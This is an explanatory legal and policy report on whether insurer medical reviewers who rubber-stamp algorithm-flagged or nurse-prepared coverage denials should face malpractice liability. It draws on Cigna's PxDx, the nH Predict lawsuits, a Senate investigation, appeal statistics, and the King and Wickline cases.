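# Malpractice and professional accountability for clinicians who rubber-stamp algorithmic coverage denials

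## How insurers and their clinicians decide to deny coverage

Health insurers in the United States use utilization review to decide whether care is medically necessary, and so whether to pay for it. An insurer's staff can approve many requests without involving a doctor, and software now approves some without involving anyone. But federal rules, a number of state laws and the policies of most health plans call for a licensed clinician to make or approve a denial on medical grounds. That clinician, often titled medical director, is the reviewer. The treating clinician cares for the patient and requested the service.

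Critics say some reviewers approve denials without examining the patient's case, a practice they call rubber-stamp review. Lawyers and doctors disagree about whether such a reviewer should be personally responsible, as a surgeon is for a careless operation, or whether the insurer that built the process is at fault.

A request has to meet the standard of medical necessity, which is worded differently across policies and laws. Network Medical Review, a company that supplies reviewers to insurers, gives one version in its policy *Appropriate Professionals for Delegated UM Cases* (2020). The policy covers services for diagnosing, treating or preventing an illness or injury that are consistent with the standard of care, and it adds that reviewers determine necessity from specific criteria. The standard of care and the criteria can conflict when a patient with an unusual history needs something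 that any specialist would order but the written criteria do not list.

### From the order to the denial letter

Suppose an oncologist orders a combination of two chemotherapy drugs for a patient whose insurer requires prior authorization (approval before treatment). The oncologist's office submits the diagnosis, the proposed drugs and the clinical notes. Some insurers pass such requests to a contractor. New Century Health's *Medical Necessity Determination Process* (2022) describes how one contractor for cancer and heart care handled them.

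A coordinator with no clinical license checks that the patient is eligible and asks the oncologist's office for anything missing. A first-level reviewer then compares the request with the applicable criteria. For a Medicare patient, these are Medicare's national and local coverage policies and five standard drug references. This reviewer can approve the request but cannot deny it. If none of the criteria supports the treatment, the file goes to a physician, who checks the same sources and can ask for published studies. The physician can approve the request at any point, but is supposed to seek a "peer-to-peer" conversation with the oncologist before denying it. New Century Health judges the two drugs as a single regimen, so it approves or denies both.

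If the physician still cannot approve the request, the contractor issues a signed letter with the clinical rationale. The contractor sends the letter directly to the patient and the oncologist as a denial if the insurer has delegated the power to deny; otherwise, the letter is only a recommendation to the insurer. Under the procedure, a company physician, the medical director or the peer reviewer can sign, so the signer may not be the person who read the file.

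Other organizations divide the work similarly. Under Altura MSO's *Denial Review and Notification* (2025), nurses send requests that don't meet the criteria to a licensed reviewer, such as a physician or pharmacist. CCHP's *UR Process*, a county health plan's procedure, lets nurses approve requests that require clinical judgment and lets clinicians who are not physicians issue administrative denials, such as for duplicate referrals or when requested information never arrives. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, also distinguishes administrative denials from denials for lack of medical necessity. The rules about clinical reviewers apply only to the latter.

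A clinician's sign-off can be brief. UnitedHealthcare's *Peer Clinical Review* (2022) reserves clinical denials for licensed peer reviewers, who record their identity and the principal reason for the denial in the company's system. Support staff then prepare the notice. Network Medical Review accepts handwritten initials or a unique electronic identifier as documentation of professional review. These records show that a licensed person acted on the file, but not what that person read or for how long.

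Everyone who handles a coverage request works under a deadline. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers (private companies that run Medicare coverage) and Medicaid managed care insurers had 14 days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. A 2024 federal rule cuts the standard limit in Medicaid managed care to 7 days, as MACPAC notes. Under New Century Health's procedure, when the contractor holds full authority and misses a Medicare deadline, the missed deadline counts as an adverse decision, even though no clinician has signed one.

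### Review during a stay and after care

Insurers also review care that has already begun. In concurrent review, the insurer decides during a hospital or nursing-home stay whether the patient still needs to be there. Retrospective review takes place after the care is over. New Century Health's procedure reproduces the deadlines set by NCQA, which accredits health plans: 72 hours for an urgent request before care, 24 hours for an urgent request during care under commercial policies, and 30 days for a review after care.

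The harm to the patient also depends on the type of denial. A patient refused prior authorization may get the treatment late or never. One whose coverage stops in the middle of a nursing-home stay has to leave or start paying, often while still unwell. After a retrospective denial, the patient has already had the care but faces a bill, so a claim of bodily injury would be hard to establish.

### Appeals and the main kinds of plan

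A patient who is denied coverage can file an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. If that fails, the case can go to external review by an organization independent of the plan. The Affordable Care Act extended external review to everyone with private coverage, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organization KFF. How the case reaches the outside reviewer depends on the plan.

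People and employers can buy a policy from an insurer, which covers the cost of claims and is overseen by state insurance regulators. Many employers instead self-insure, covering the cost of claims themselves and typically hiring an insurer to administer them. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans. ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these plans from state insurance law and restricts lawsuits by their members. Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, either pays for care directly or contracts with managed care plans.

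The percentages below come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which averaged the 2025 figures of the largest insurers in each market. They exclude prescription drugs.

| Kind of plan | Main rules on review | After a failed internal appeal | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy bought from an insurer | State law above a federal floor | External review at the patient's request | 18% (HealthCare.gov policies only) | 43% (HealthCare.gov policies only) |
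| Self-insured employer plan | ERISA | External review at the patient's request | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Medicare Advantage | Federal Medicare rules | Automatic independent review | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | Federal rules and state contracts | No automatic outside medical review | 14% | 47% |

The high overturn rates are hard to interpret because few patients appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases. A denial may be overturned because the first reviewer was wrong or because the doctor's office later supplied a missing document. Federal inspectors have also suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may review first appeals more carefully than the original requests because any denial they uphold automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

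Whether a clinician must review a denial also depends on the type of plan. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and the insurer may not decide necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances. Medicaid managed care rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make the decision but do not mention software. In June 2026, MACPAC recommended that the federal government state explicitly that automated tools cannot deny care alone, and that it add a similar reviewer requirement to the rules for Medicaid programs that pay for care directly. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review, but as of May 2026 no federal guidance had explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials made on clinical grounds.

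### Where software enters

Insurers use software at nearly every step of this process, from turning faxed records into data to drafting the letter. According to MACPAC, most plans let the software approve a request or refer it to a person, but not deny it. As a result, the reviewer usually starts with a request that a program or a nurse has already been unable to approve.

The older kind of coverage algorithm follows fixed rules that people wrote. Each request or bill carries one code for the diagnosis and another for the service. The program passes it if the diagnosis is on the insurer's list for that service, and otherwise flags it for denial or further review. Cigna's PxDx works this way. Anyone with access to the list can find out why a request failed. The weakness is that the program has no information about the patient beyond the codes.

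A machine-learning model derives its own rule from past cases. One insurer told regulators that a product from the vendor Cohere looks for patterns linking patients' attributes to clinicians' earlier decisions, estimates the probability that a new request meets medical necessity, and approves the request if that probability passes a preset threshold. Other models estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) points out that these models rarely have data about who could help the patient at home. A model trained on an insurer's old decisions will also repeat the mistakes in them. A reviewer who receives such a prediction often has no written rule to check it against, only the patient's record.

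Software can influence a reviewer without recommending a decision. Several insurers told regulators that they use or are exploring AI to extract relevant passages from medical records or summarize clinical notes for the clinician who decides. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that such summaries may give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer. For example, a summary of a 300-page chart might report how far the patient can walk but omit a fall recorded in the night nurse's notes. A reviewer who relied on that summary could end the patient's nursing-home coverage in good faith, without violating a ban on denials by software. Mello and colleagues cite no measurement of how often summaries mislead reviewers, and they describe concrete evidence about these tools in insurance as scarce.

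The most complete count of insurers' AI use comes from a survey that regulators in 16 states sent to large insurers in October 2024. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, compiled by staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), covers the 93 companies that took part. Of these, 78 (84%) used AI for some purpose, but not necessarily for coverage decisions, since the figure also counts uses such as marketing and fraud detection. Mello and colleagues put the share using it for prior authorization at 37%. That figure appears to include companies that only planned to use it, because 18 companies had such a system in production and 16 more expected one within a year, a total of 37% of the 93. About one company in five was therefore using AI in prior authorization at the time of the survey. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial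 Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives 29%, which matches the same 18 companies divided by the 62 answers that reported current or planned use.

Of the 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval. Only 9 were doing so for denial, and 4 of those had put it into production. Across all their operations, 54 of 84 companies reported that none of their AI ran without human intervention. But 57 had at least some models that suggest an answer to the person deciding, and 65 had some that supply information without a suggestion. If AI contributes to wrongful denials at these companies, it probably does so mostly through a human reviewer.

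The survey covered individual, employer and student policies, but not Medicare Advantage, Medicaid or self-insured plans. Its definition of AI also excluded programs that follow fixed rules, so a code-matching tool would not count toward the 84%. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a higher figure from a summer 2026 survey, in which 97% of respondents from health plans and other payers said their organizations were piloting or using AI. This evidence is much weaker because only about 30 of the 70 executives surveyed came from payers.

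### What a signature commits the clinician to

A patient harmed by a coverage denial can sue the clinician for damages for malpractice (professional negligence), but must show that the clinician owed the patient a standard of care, fell below it and so caused an injury. A state licensing board can discipline the clinician, up to revoking their license, whether or not anyone sues, but this pays the patient nothing. The patient can also sue the insurer for the unpaid benefit or, where the law allows, for damages for bad faith, meaning that the insurer unreasonably denied, delayed or mishandled the claim. The agencies that regulate insurers can audit a company, order it to change its practices and penalize it.

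Paterick (2024), in *Physician Utilization Review*, argues that utilization review intrudes on the relationship between physician and patient, and so raises questions of liability for the reviewing physician as well as the treating one. Whether a reviewer is liable depends on what a clinician commits to by signing a denial.

A clinician's signature on a denial can be read as certifying that the request does not meet the plan's criteria. This is a statement about coverage, and the patient remains free to get the care and pay for it. The signature can also be read as the use of a medical license to judge that this patient does not need the treatment, which nobody can responsibly do without looking at the patient's case. Insurers' own documents support both readings. Insurers measure requests against written criteria and accept a set of initials as proof of review, which fits the first reading.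 But they also require a licensed professional with relevant clinical training or experience, which is hard to explain if the reviewer is only checking a list.

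## What is known about rubber-stamp review

Outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer does before signing a denial. The public evidence consists mainly of one doctor's testimony, internal Cigna documents that reporters obtained, a Senate investigation and the results of appeals. Most of it concerns how fast reviewers worked or how often insurers refused to pay, and much less of it shows what reviewers read.

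### A reviewer who relied on nurses

One of the best-known cases, which involved no software, began in 2014, when Aetna refused a monthly dose of immunoglobulin to Gillen Washington, a California college student with a rare immune disorder, because his blood tests were out of date. While appealing, he developed pneumonia and went to the hospital with a collapsed lung. He sued Aetna for breach of contract and bad faith, and his lawyer questioned Jay Ken Iinuma, the medical director who had denied the request.

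Dr. Jay Iinuma, a former Aetna medical director, testified under oath on October 13, 2016 (California Healthline, *Deposition of Dr. Jay Iinuma*, 2018). He said he never looked at patients' records himself but relied on the "pertinent information" a nurse gave him, and sometimes called the nurse for more (Advisory Board, *Former Aetna medical director says he never reviewed patient records*, 2018). He also said that Aetna had trained him to work this way, and that he had no experience treating the disease that the patient, Washington, had (KFF Health News, *California’s Regulators To Investigate Aetna’s Medical Coverage Decisions*).

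After CNN reported the testimony in February 2018, both of California's health insurance regulators opened inquiries, and Colorado, Connecticut and Washington State soon did the same. Aetna replied that its medical directors review "all necessary available medical information" and released a new sworn statement from Iinuma. AJMC's *Connecticut, Colorado, and Washington Join California in Aetna Probe* (2018) reports that Iinuma said in the statement that he had misunderstood the question and had read the relevant portions of patients' records, though not the entire records.

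So the doctor gave two conflicting accounts under oath. A trial might have resolved the conflict, but Aetna settled (Bad Faith Insider, *Aetna Settles California Suit That Led to Insurance Department Investigation*, 2019). The outcome of the state inquiries is unclear.

Even on the first account, reading the file may not have helped Washington. Aetna argued that patients with his disorder need regular blood tests and that he had missed his. A doctor who read the file would have seen the missed tests, but also that he had been on the drug for years and, according to his lawyer, clearly needed it.

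ICD10monitor's *The More Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* compares denials by algorithm with what Iinuma described. It concludes that the physician's shortcut is much the same, although an algorithm lacks the nurse's judgment and can flag claims far faster. A doctor who sees only a summary depends on the person or software that wrote it.

### Cigna's PxDx: 1.2 seconds a claim

Cigna doctors who used PxDx, the code-matching program, relied on even less information. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the program in 2023 using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Former employees said the software sent claims with mismatched codes to medical directors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

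According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. Spending four minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the list, said that requiring doctors to review each rejection manually would mean hiring many more of them.

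The speed also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said that a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, probably too little to justify a conventional review. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

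Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor, who unlike the first seems to have looked at his records, upheld the denial because they showed no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

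Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after patients have received them. It said the program is neither AI nor an algorithm and does not deny anyone care. In an undated reply, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of claims that go through PxDx, that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code, and that providers in its network should not bill patients for the denied service.

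Cigna is right that these patients had already had their tests, so the usual harm from a denial was a bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less, since a fixed list can be used to flag claims for denial as easily as a machine-learning model can. The 94% figure is harder to reconcile with the leaked figures. If 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in two months, which seems like a lot for 50 procedures at a company with 18 million members. The 94% and the 300,000 may describe different periods.

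The more important dispute is whether doctors reviewed the claims. Cigna says its process ensures that medical directors review claims whose codes do not match. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that." An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is hard to reconcile with Cigna's account.

Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare's administrative denials of wrongly coded claims. But ProPublica points out that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's letter said that his test was not "medically necessary" and carried a medical director's signature. Even if PxDx was only a coding check, Cigna presented its results as medical judgments. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which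 requires them to be objective and flexible when evaluating each case.

### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Debby Day, a physician who reviewed cases for Cigna from 2005 to 2022, described pressure to work fast on prior authorizations, where a denial can stop treatment before it starts. Nurses sent her the cases they wanted to deny or were unsure about. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), written for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reports her account along with company emails, a recorded call and two of the monthly "dashboards" Cigna used to track its doctors' output.

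The dashboards, from January and February 2022, listed a "handle time" for each kind of case. It was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took. Day and others said they were the maximum a doctor was supposed to spend.

Each doctor also had a score. The reporters worked out that it matched a formula: the number of cases of each type multiplied by the handle time for that type, added up and divided by the hours worked. The formula exactly reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. A doctor who worked 160 hours in a month and handled only prior authorizations would need 2,400 cases, or one every four minutes, to score 100%. Spending eight minutes on each case would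 halve the score, regardless of the quality of the decisions.

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. She refused to change how she worked, and retired in 2022. She said some colleagues kept pace by pasting in the denial language a nurse had prepared and moving on, a habit known inside the company as "click and close." Another former medical director described the same practice.

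Day's own cases suggest the kinds of errors that fast reviewers could miss. In one, a nurse recommended against an ultrasound of a patient's neck, but the injury was to the hip, and the scan was needed. In another, the nurse listed a newborn's mother as the patient.

Cigna described Day as a "disgruntled former employee" and said it does not allow medical directors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, without saying how, and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since a denial requires closer review, a letter and sometimes a phone call. The second former medical director said a doctor in a hurry would deny instead, because the nurses had already drafted the wording for a denial.

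Cigna denied that medical directors' compensation depended on handle times or denials, but in 2019 Day's boss had emailed her that transaction volume was one of the factors in raises, bonuses and stock awards. The emails and the call show that Cigna pressed at least one reviewer to work faster, but not how many denials were wrong as a result. Day said she had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her.

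### The allegations about nH Predict

nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay for several Medicare Advantage insurers. It projects how long a patient will need such care, based on the experience of similar patients. In a class action in Minnesota, patients allege that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to cut off their coverage. A similar suit in Kentucky accuses Humana, which has contracted with naviHealth since 2017, of using AI to deny care "summarily."

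*AI-Generated Denials*, a Note in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes the case of Carol Clemens, one of the Minnesota plaintiffs, as alleged in her complaint. Clemens entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse, and her doctor prescribed a stay until at least January 18, 2024. After ten days, her insurer said it would stop paying. At that point she could not walk without help, eat solid food or say more than a few words at a time. The insurer rejected her appeal a day after she submitted it. She went home on January 3, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. If the complaint is accurate, the decision was a bad one, but her condition and the speed of the rejection do not show what the reviewer read.

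The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined employees who departed from nH Predict's projections. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) cites press reports of performance goals that required reviewers to follow the algorithm's recommendations strictly. A reviewer with such a goal could still disagree with the software, but doing so could hurt their standing.

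The subcommittee had also obtained a naviHealth document that appears to project 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. This is the most specific public evidence that a projection may have determined when coverage ended, but it is a single case, and the reviewer may have had independent reasons for the denial.

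UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make prior authorization decisions about admission to facilities, and that an internal presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS all say that only clinicians can issue a final denial on medical grounds. This policy doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs, because a clinician can sign whatever the software suggests.

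Accounts of the Minnesota suit often cite a 90% figure. ICD10monitor, for example, reports that the algorithm "allegedly has a 90-percent error rate." The plaintiffs' figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the error rate for all denials.

### What the Senate investigators found

The October 2024 report by the subcommittee's majority staff draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It focuses on post-acute care, meaning stays in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals after an illness or injury. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for this care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

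UnitedHealthcare's denials rose fastest, from 8.7% of post-acute requests in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its overall denial rate barely moved. Its denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company moved management of post-acute care to naviHealth during 2021 and was testing other tools in the same period. One sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to minutes of an April 2021 meeting, testing had produced "faster handle times" and more denials, and the extra denials were due to evidence against the request that the original review had missed.

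If that explanation is right, the software was helping reviewers catch unjustified requests. The subcommittee was more suspicious because the committee that oversaw the tool was also worried about the cost of manual review. The minutes don't include the cases, so they can't show which reading is right. The subcommittee acknowledged that the document did not show the model denying requests in place of clinicians. The document indicated that clinicians who used the model denied requests more often.

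The evidence on the other two companies, CVS and Humana, has less to do with software. CVS calculated that denying prior authorization requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It told the subcommittee that reviewers could see its software's recommendations but that it did not instruct them to look. At Humana, denials for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to evaluate and deny such requests. The subcommittee could not determine how much Humana used automation in its denials.

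The report therefore documents a sharp rise in denials at a time of growing automation, along with a financial motive, but it doesn't prove that algorithms caused the rise. It describes rubber-stamping as a risk, warning that reviewers "may face pressure" to accept the software's recommendations even where the software can only approve requests.

### Why overturn rates are not error rates

Appeals may be an imperfect outside check on reviewers' work because overturn rates vary widely between insurers. Average rates for 2025 ranged from 43% on HealthCare.gov to 67% in Medicare Advantage. Within Medicare Advantage, KFF found that Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of appealed denials and Centene more than 90%.

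Denial rates are also hard to compare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth handled one, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has published more detailed figures, for June 2024, on post-acute care at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities, and its *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the other two settings. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines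 the two. The last column below is the share of denials that patients appealed multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeeded.

| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | Denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
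| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The 80.7% in the first row covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and includes partial reversals, which may help explain why it is higher than the 67% that the largest companies reported for 2025.

Out of every 100 nursing-facility denials, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. Nobody reconsidered the other 82. If every reversal fixed a mistake, the appeals alone show only that the error rate was somewhere between 17%, if all 82 were correct, and 99%, if all 82 were wrong.

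The appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical, and a reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. Sometimes documents arrive after the first review. KFF also points out that losing before the independent reviewer hurts a Medicare Advantage plan's quality rating, so the plan may prefer to give in to the few patients who appeal.

A better way to measure errors is to have experts review a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. According to the Senate report, 13% of the denials in the sample should have been approvals, which would amount to about 85,000 requests over the year. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year, so treating the overturn rate as the error rate would have overstated the problem at least sixfold.

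The plaintiffs' 90% figure has the same weakness. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials when patients appealed, which makes a figure above 90% believable. But those denials were refusals to admit patients, whereas Clemens and others complain of coverage that stopped partway through a stay.

A true error rate would not measure rubber-stamping either. If the software or the nurse is usually right, a doctor who signs without reviewing the case will often be right too, and even a careful doctor will sometimes be wrong.

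### Proved, alleged and unknown

The evidence for rubber-stamp review is strongest for PxDx. A reviewer cannot read a file in 1.2 seconds, whatever a court might decide counts as examining one, and the former employees' accounts match the documents. It is also well established that Cigna scored its reviewers on volume and that UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials rose steeply.

Press reports and the 2019 document give some support to the claims that nH Predict in effect determined when coverage ended and that UnitedHealth punished staff who disagreed with the algorithm, but these claims remain allegations. Iinuma's original testimony would have been a kind of proof, but he contradicted it.

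It is not known how common the practice is elsewhere. Muney said he had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, which did not directly say whether it uses one. The most useful facts would be how often reviewers reject a proposed denial, how long they spend on it and which records they open, all of which insurers could collect from their own systems. UnitedHealth published an audit of its coverage policies in November 2026, but *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the audit covered only how the company writes its criteria, not how reviewers apply them.

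## The case for treating rubber-stamp review as malpractice

Supporters of malpractice liability consider signing a denial a medical act because it overrules the treating clinician's judgment of what the patient needs. Few patients can pay for a hospital stay or a course of chemotherapy themselves, so the reviewer often determines whether they get the care. They argue that a clinician with that much power over treatment owes the patient professional care, and that one who signs without looking at the case has provided none.

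The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, takes this position. Henry reports in *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization* that delegates to its 2026 annual meeting voted to treat reviewers' decisions as medical decisions. AMA policy now calls for insurers' medical directors to be "held accountable and liable" for these decisions, including those on prior authorization. The AMA also plans to seek laws requiring reviewers to give their full name, specialty and national provider number, since a patient would struggle to sue a doctor whose name the insurer withholds. Physicians Practice (2026) reported that the delegates also opposed using AI as a substitute for physician review.

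The idea that physicians who work for insurers have professional duties to patients predates the software. The AMA's *Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022), a section of its ethics code, requires physicians who use their medical knowledge on behalf of an insurer to still act in patients' best interests. The code's background report, the AMA's *Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (1999), was written in response to a resolution on when an insurer's medical director is practicing medicine. An ethics code cannot create a legal duty, but a patient's lawyer could use it to show what doctors expect of one another.

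Supporters also argue from fairness. Wargotz (2026), in *Your doctor has to beg AI for permission to save your life*, objects that denials leave the treating doctor legally liable. Brad Wenstrup, a doctor and former congressman, writes in The Hill's *When insurers deny care, patients pay the price* (2026) that nobody holds insurers accountable for denials that harm patients. The Michigan State Medical Society would hold review firms accountable for medical decisions based on their reviews, which makes the company responsible but not necessarily the doctor who signed.

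No state or federal statute appears to name rubber-stamp review as malpractice. A patient would have to rely on general negligence law and prove duty, breach, causation and damages. The best-known cases come from California, and none ended with an appellate court holding a reviewer liable.

### Duty without a doctor-patient relationship

Malpractice normally requires a doctor-patient relationship. A reviewer never meets the patient, prescribes nothing and works for the payer. CompPartners, a company that reviews treatment requests in California's workers' compensation system, relied on these facts when an injured worker sued it. It argued in its brief to the state's supreme court that a reviewer provides neither treatment nor advice, and that no physician-patient relationship created a duty of care (CompPartners, 2016).

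The worker, Kirk King, had hurt his back in 2008 and took Klonopin, a sedative, for the anxiety and depression that followed. In July 2013, Naresh Sharma, an anesthesiologist at CompPartners, decided that the drug was medically unnecessary. King stopped taking it at once and had four seizures. King and his wife said that Sharma neither authorized a gradual reduction in the dose nor warned of the danger of stopping suddenly.

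In *King v. Comppartners, Inc* (2016), the California Court of Appeal found that a reviewer can owe a patient a duty of care. In an earlier case, *Palmer v. Superior Court*, the court had reasoned that utilization review requires medical judgment and can establish a physician-patient relationship. But the *King* court did not hold the reviewer, Sharma, to every duty a treating doctor owes. *California Court Of Appeal Issues A Utilization Review Determination To Watch*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Haight Brown & Bonesteel, explains that courts would have to settle the scope of the duty case by case. The complaint did not include enough facts to do that, such as what Sharma knew about the risk of seizures, so the court let King rewrite it.

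A limited duty of this kind addresses much of CompPartners' objection. A reviewer could owe the patient a competent reading of the file and a decision that does not create an obvious new danger, without becoming responsible for the patient's overall care.

King never got to test that theory. In *King v. CompPartners, Inc.* (2018), the California Supreme Court ruled that workers' compensation was his only remedy. The system pays injured workers without proof of fault, and in exchange they give up the right to sue their employers. The court extended this protection from lawsuits to the reviewers whom employers must use. It did not decide whether Sharma owed King a duty of care.

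The Kings added in their briefs that Sharma had signed a nurse's draft denial without reading King's records or contacting the prescribing doctor. The California Supreme Court said that proof of this would not change the result. The allegation described almost pure rubber-stamp review, but it failed for reasons unrelated to whether the review was negligent.

The ruling does not bar suits outside workers' compensation. Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who agreed with the result, wrote of common-law remedies "otherwise available" to people harmed by "negligent or botched utilization review procedures." He evidently assumed that such people could sue unless a statute prevented it. His remark is not binding, and ERISA would be an obstacle to suits over many employer plans.

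Patients who sue for ordinary negligence may not need a doctor-patient relationship. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and courts make an exception only when public policy clearly supports it. They consider factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. A doctor who ends payment for a hospital stay can easily foresee that the patient will go home. Courts in other states can start from a narrower rule.

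The licensing requirement helps the patient's case. In *HMO Medical Directors and Professional Sanctions*, a 1998 FindLaw article, the lawyer Francis Serbaroli observes that a medical director may struggle to deny practicing medicine when the job requires a medical license. A year earlier, an Arizona court had called a medical director's coverage decisions "medical" in a disciplinary case. Under New York law, a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that arranges care through its own network, does not practice medicine. Serbaroli foresaw the odd result that doctors employed by an HMO there might be practicing medicine even though the company was not.

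### What a competent reviewer would have read and asked

The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986) describes one reviewer's decision in unusual detail. Lois Wickline, who was in her forties and covered by Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, had a blockage in the main artery above her legs. In January 1977, surgeons replaced part of the artery with a synthetic graft, operated again the same day to remove a clot, and operated a third time five days later to relieve spasms in her blood vessels. Her surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, wanted to keep her in the hospital for eight days beyond her planned discharge to watch for clots and infection.

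A Medi-Cal nurse read the request form and did not think it justified all eight days. She could not refuse the request herself, so she called William Glassman, a surgeon working as a Medi-Cal reviewer, who approved four. Glassman signed the form after making the decision. The spaces for the nurse's recommendation and his reasons were blank, and he could not remember why he had chosen four days.

When lawyers later showed him the form, Glassman said he presumed Wickline had no trouble with her temperature, diet or bowels because the form listed none. The form also recorded that she could walk with help. Wickline's lawyers argued that these signs had little to do with the circulation in her leg, the reason she was in the hospital.

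The medical witnesses disagreed about what Glassman should have done. Polonsky testified that a doctor making such a decision had to see the patient, read the chart or talk to a treating doctor. Harry Kaufman, Glassman's supervisor, testified that the form was enough and that reviewers did not call treating doctors because they already had too much work.

The judges did not criticize the procedure, and Paterick concludes from this that they implicitly accepted Kaufman's view. But they decided the case on another ground, so their silence is weak evidence. Paterick also lists the minimum standards that a patient's lawyer would use today: a licensed physician should make any denial, get the necessary information by reading the chart and consulting the treating doctor as appropriate, bring in a specialist when needed, and record the reasons.

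By those standards, a reviewer who signs a batch of denials without opening a file clearly falls short. A reviewer who reads a summary by a nurse or a program is harder to judge. A summary may be enough for a routine scan. For a patient like Wickline, a competent reviewer would want to know what the surgeon feared and how anyone at home would notice it. For King, the obvious question was what would happen if he stopped the drug the next day.

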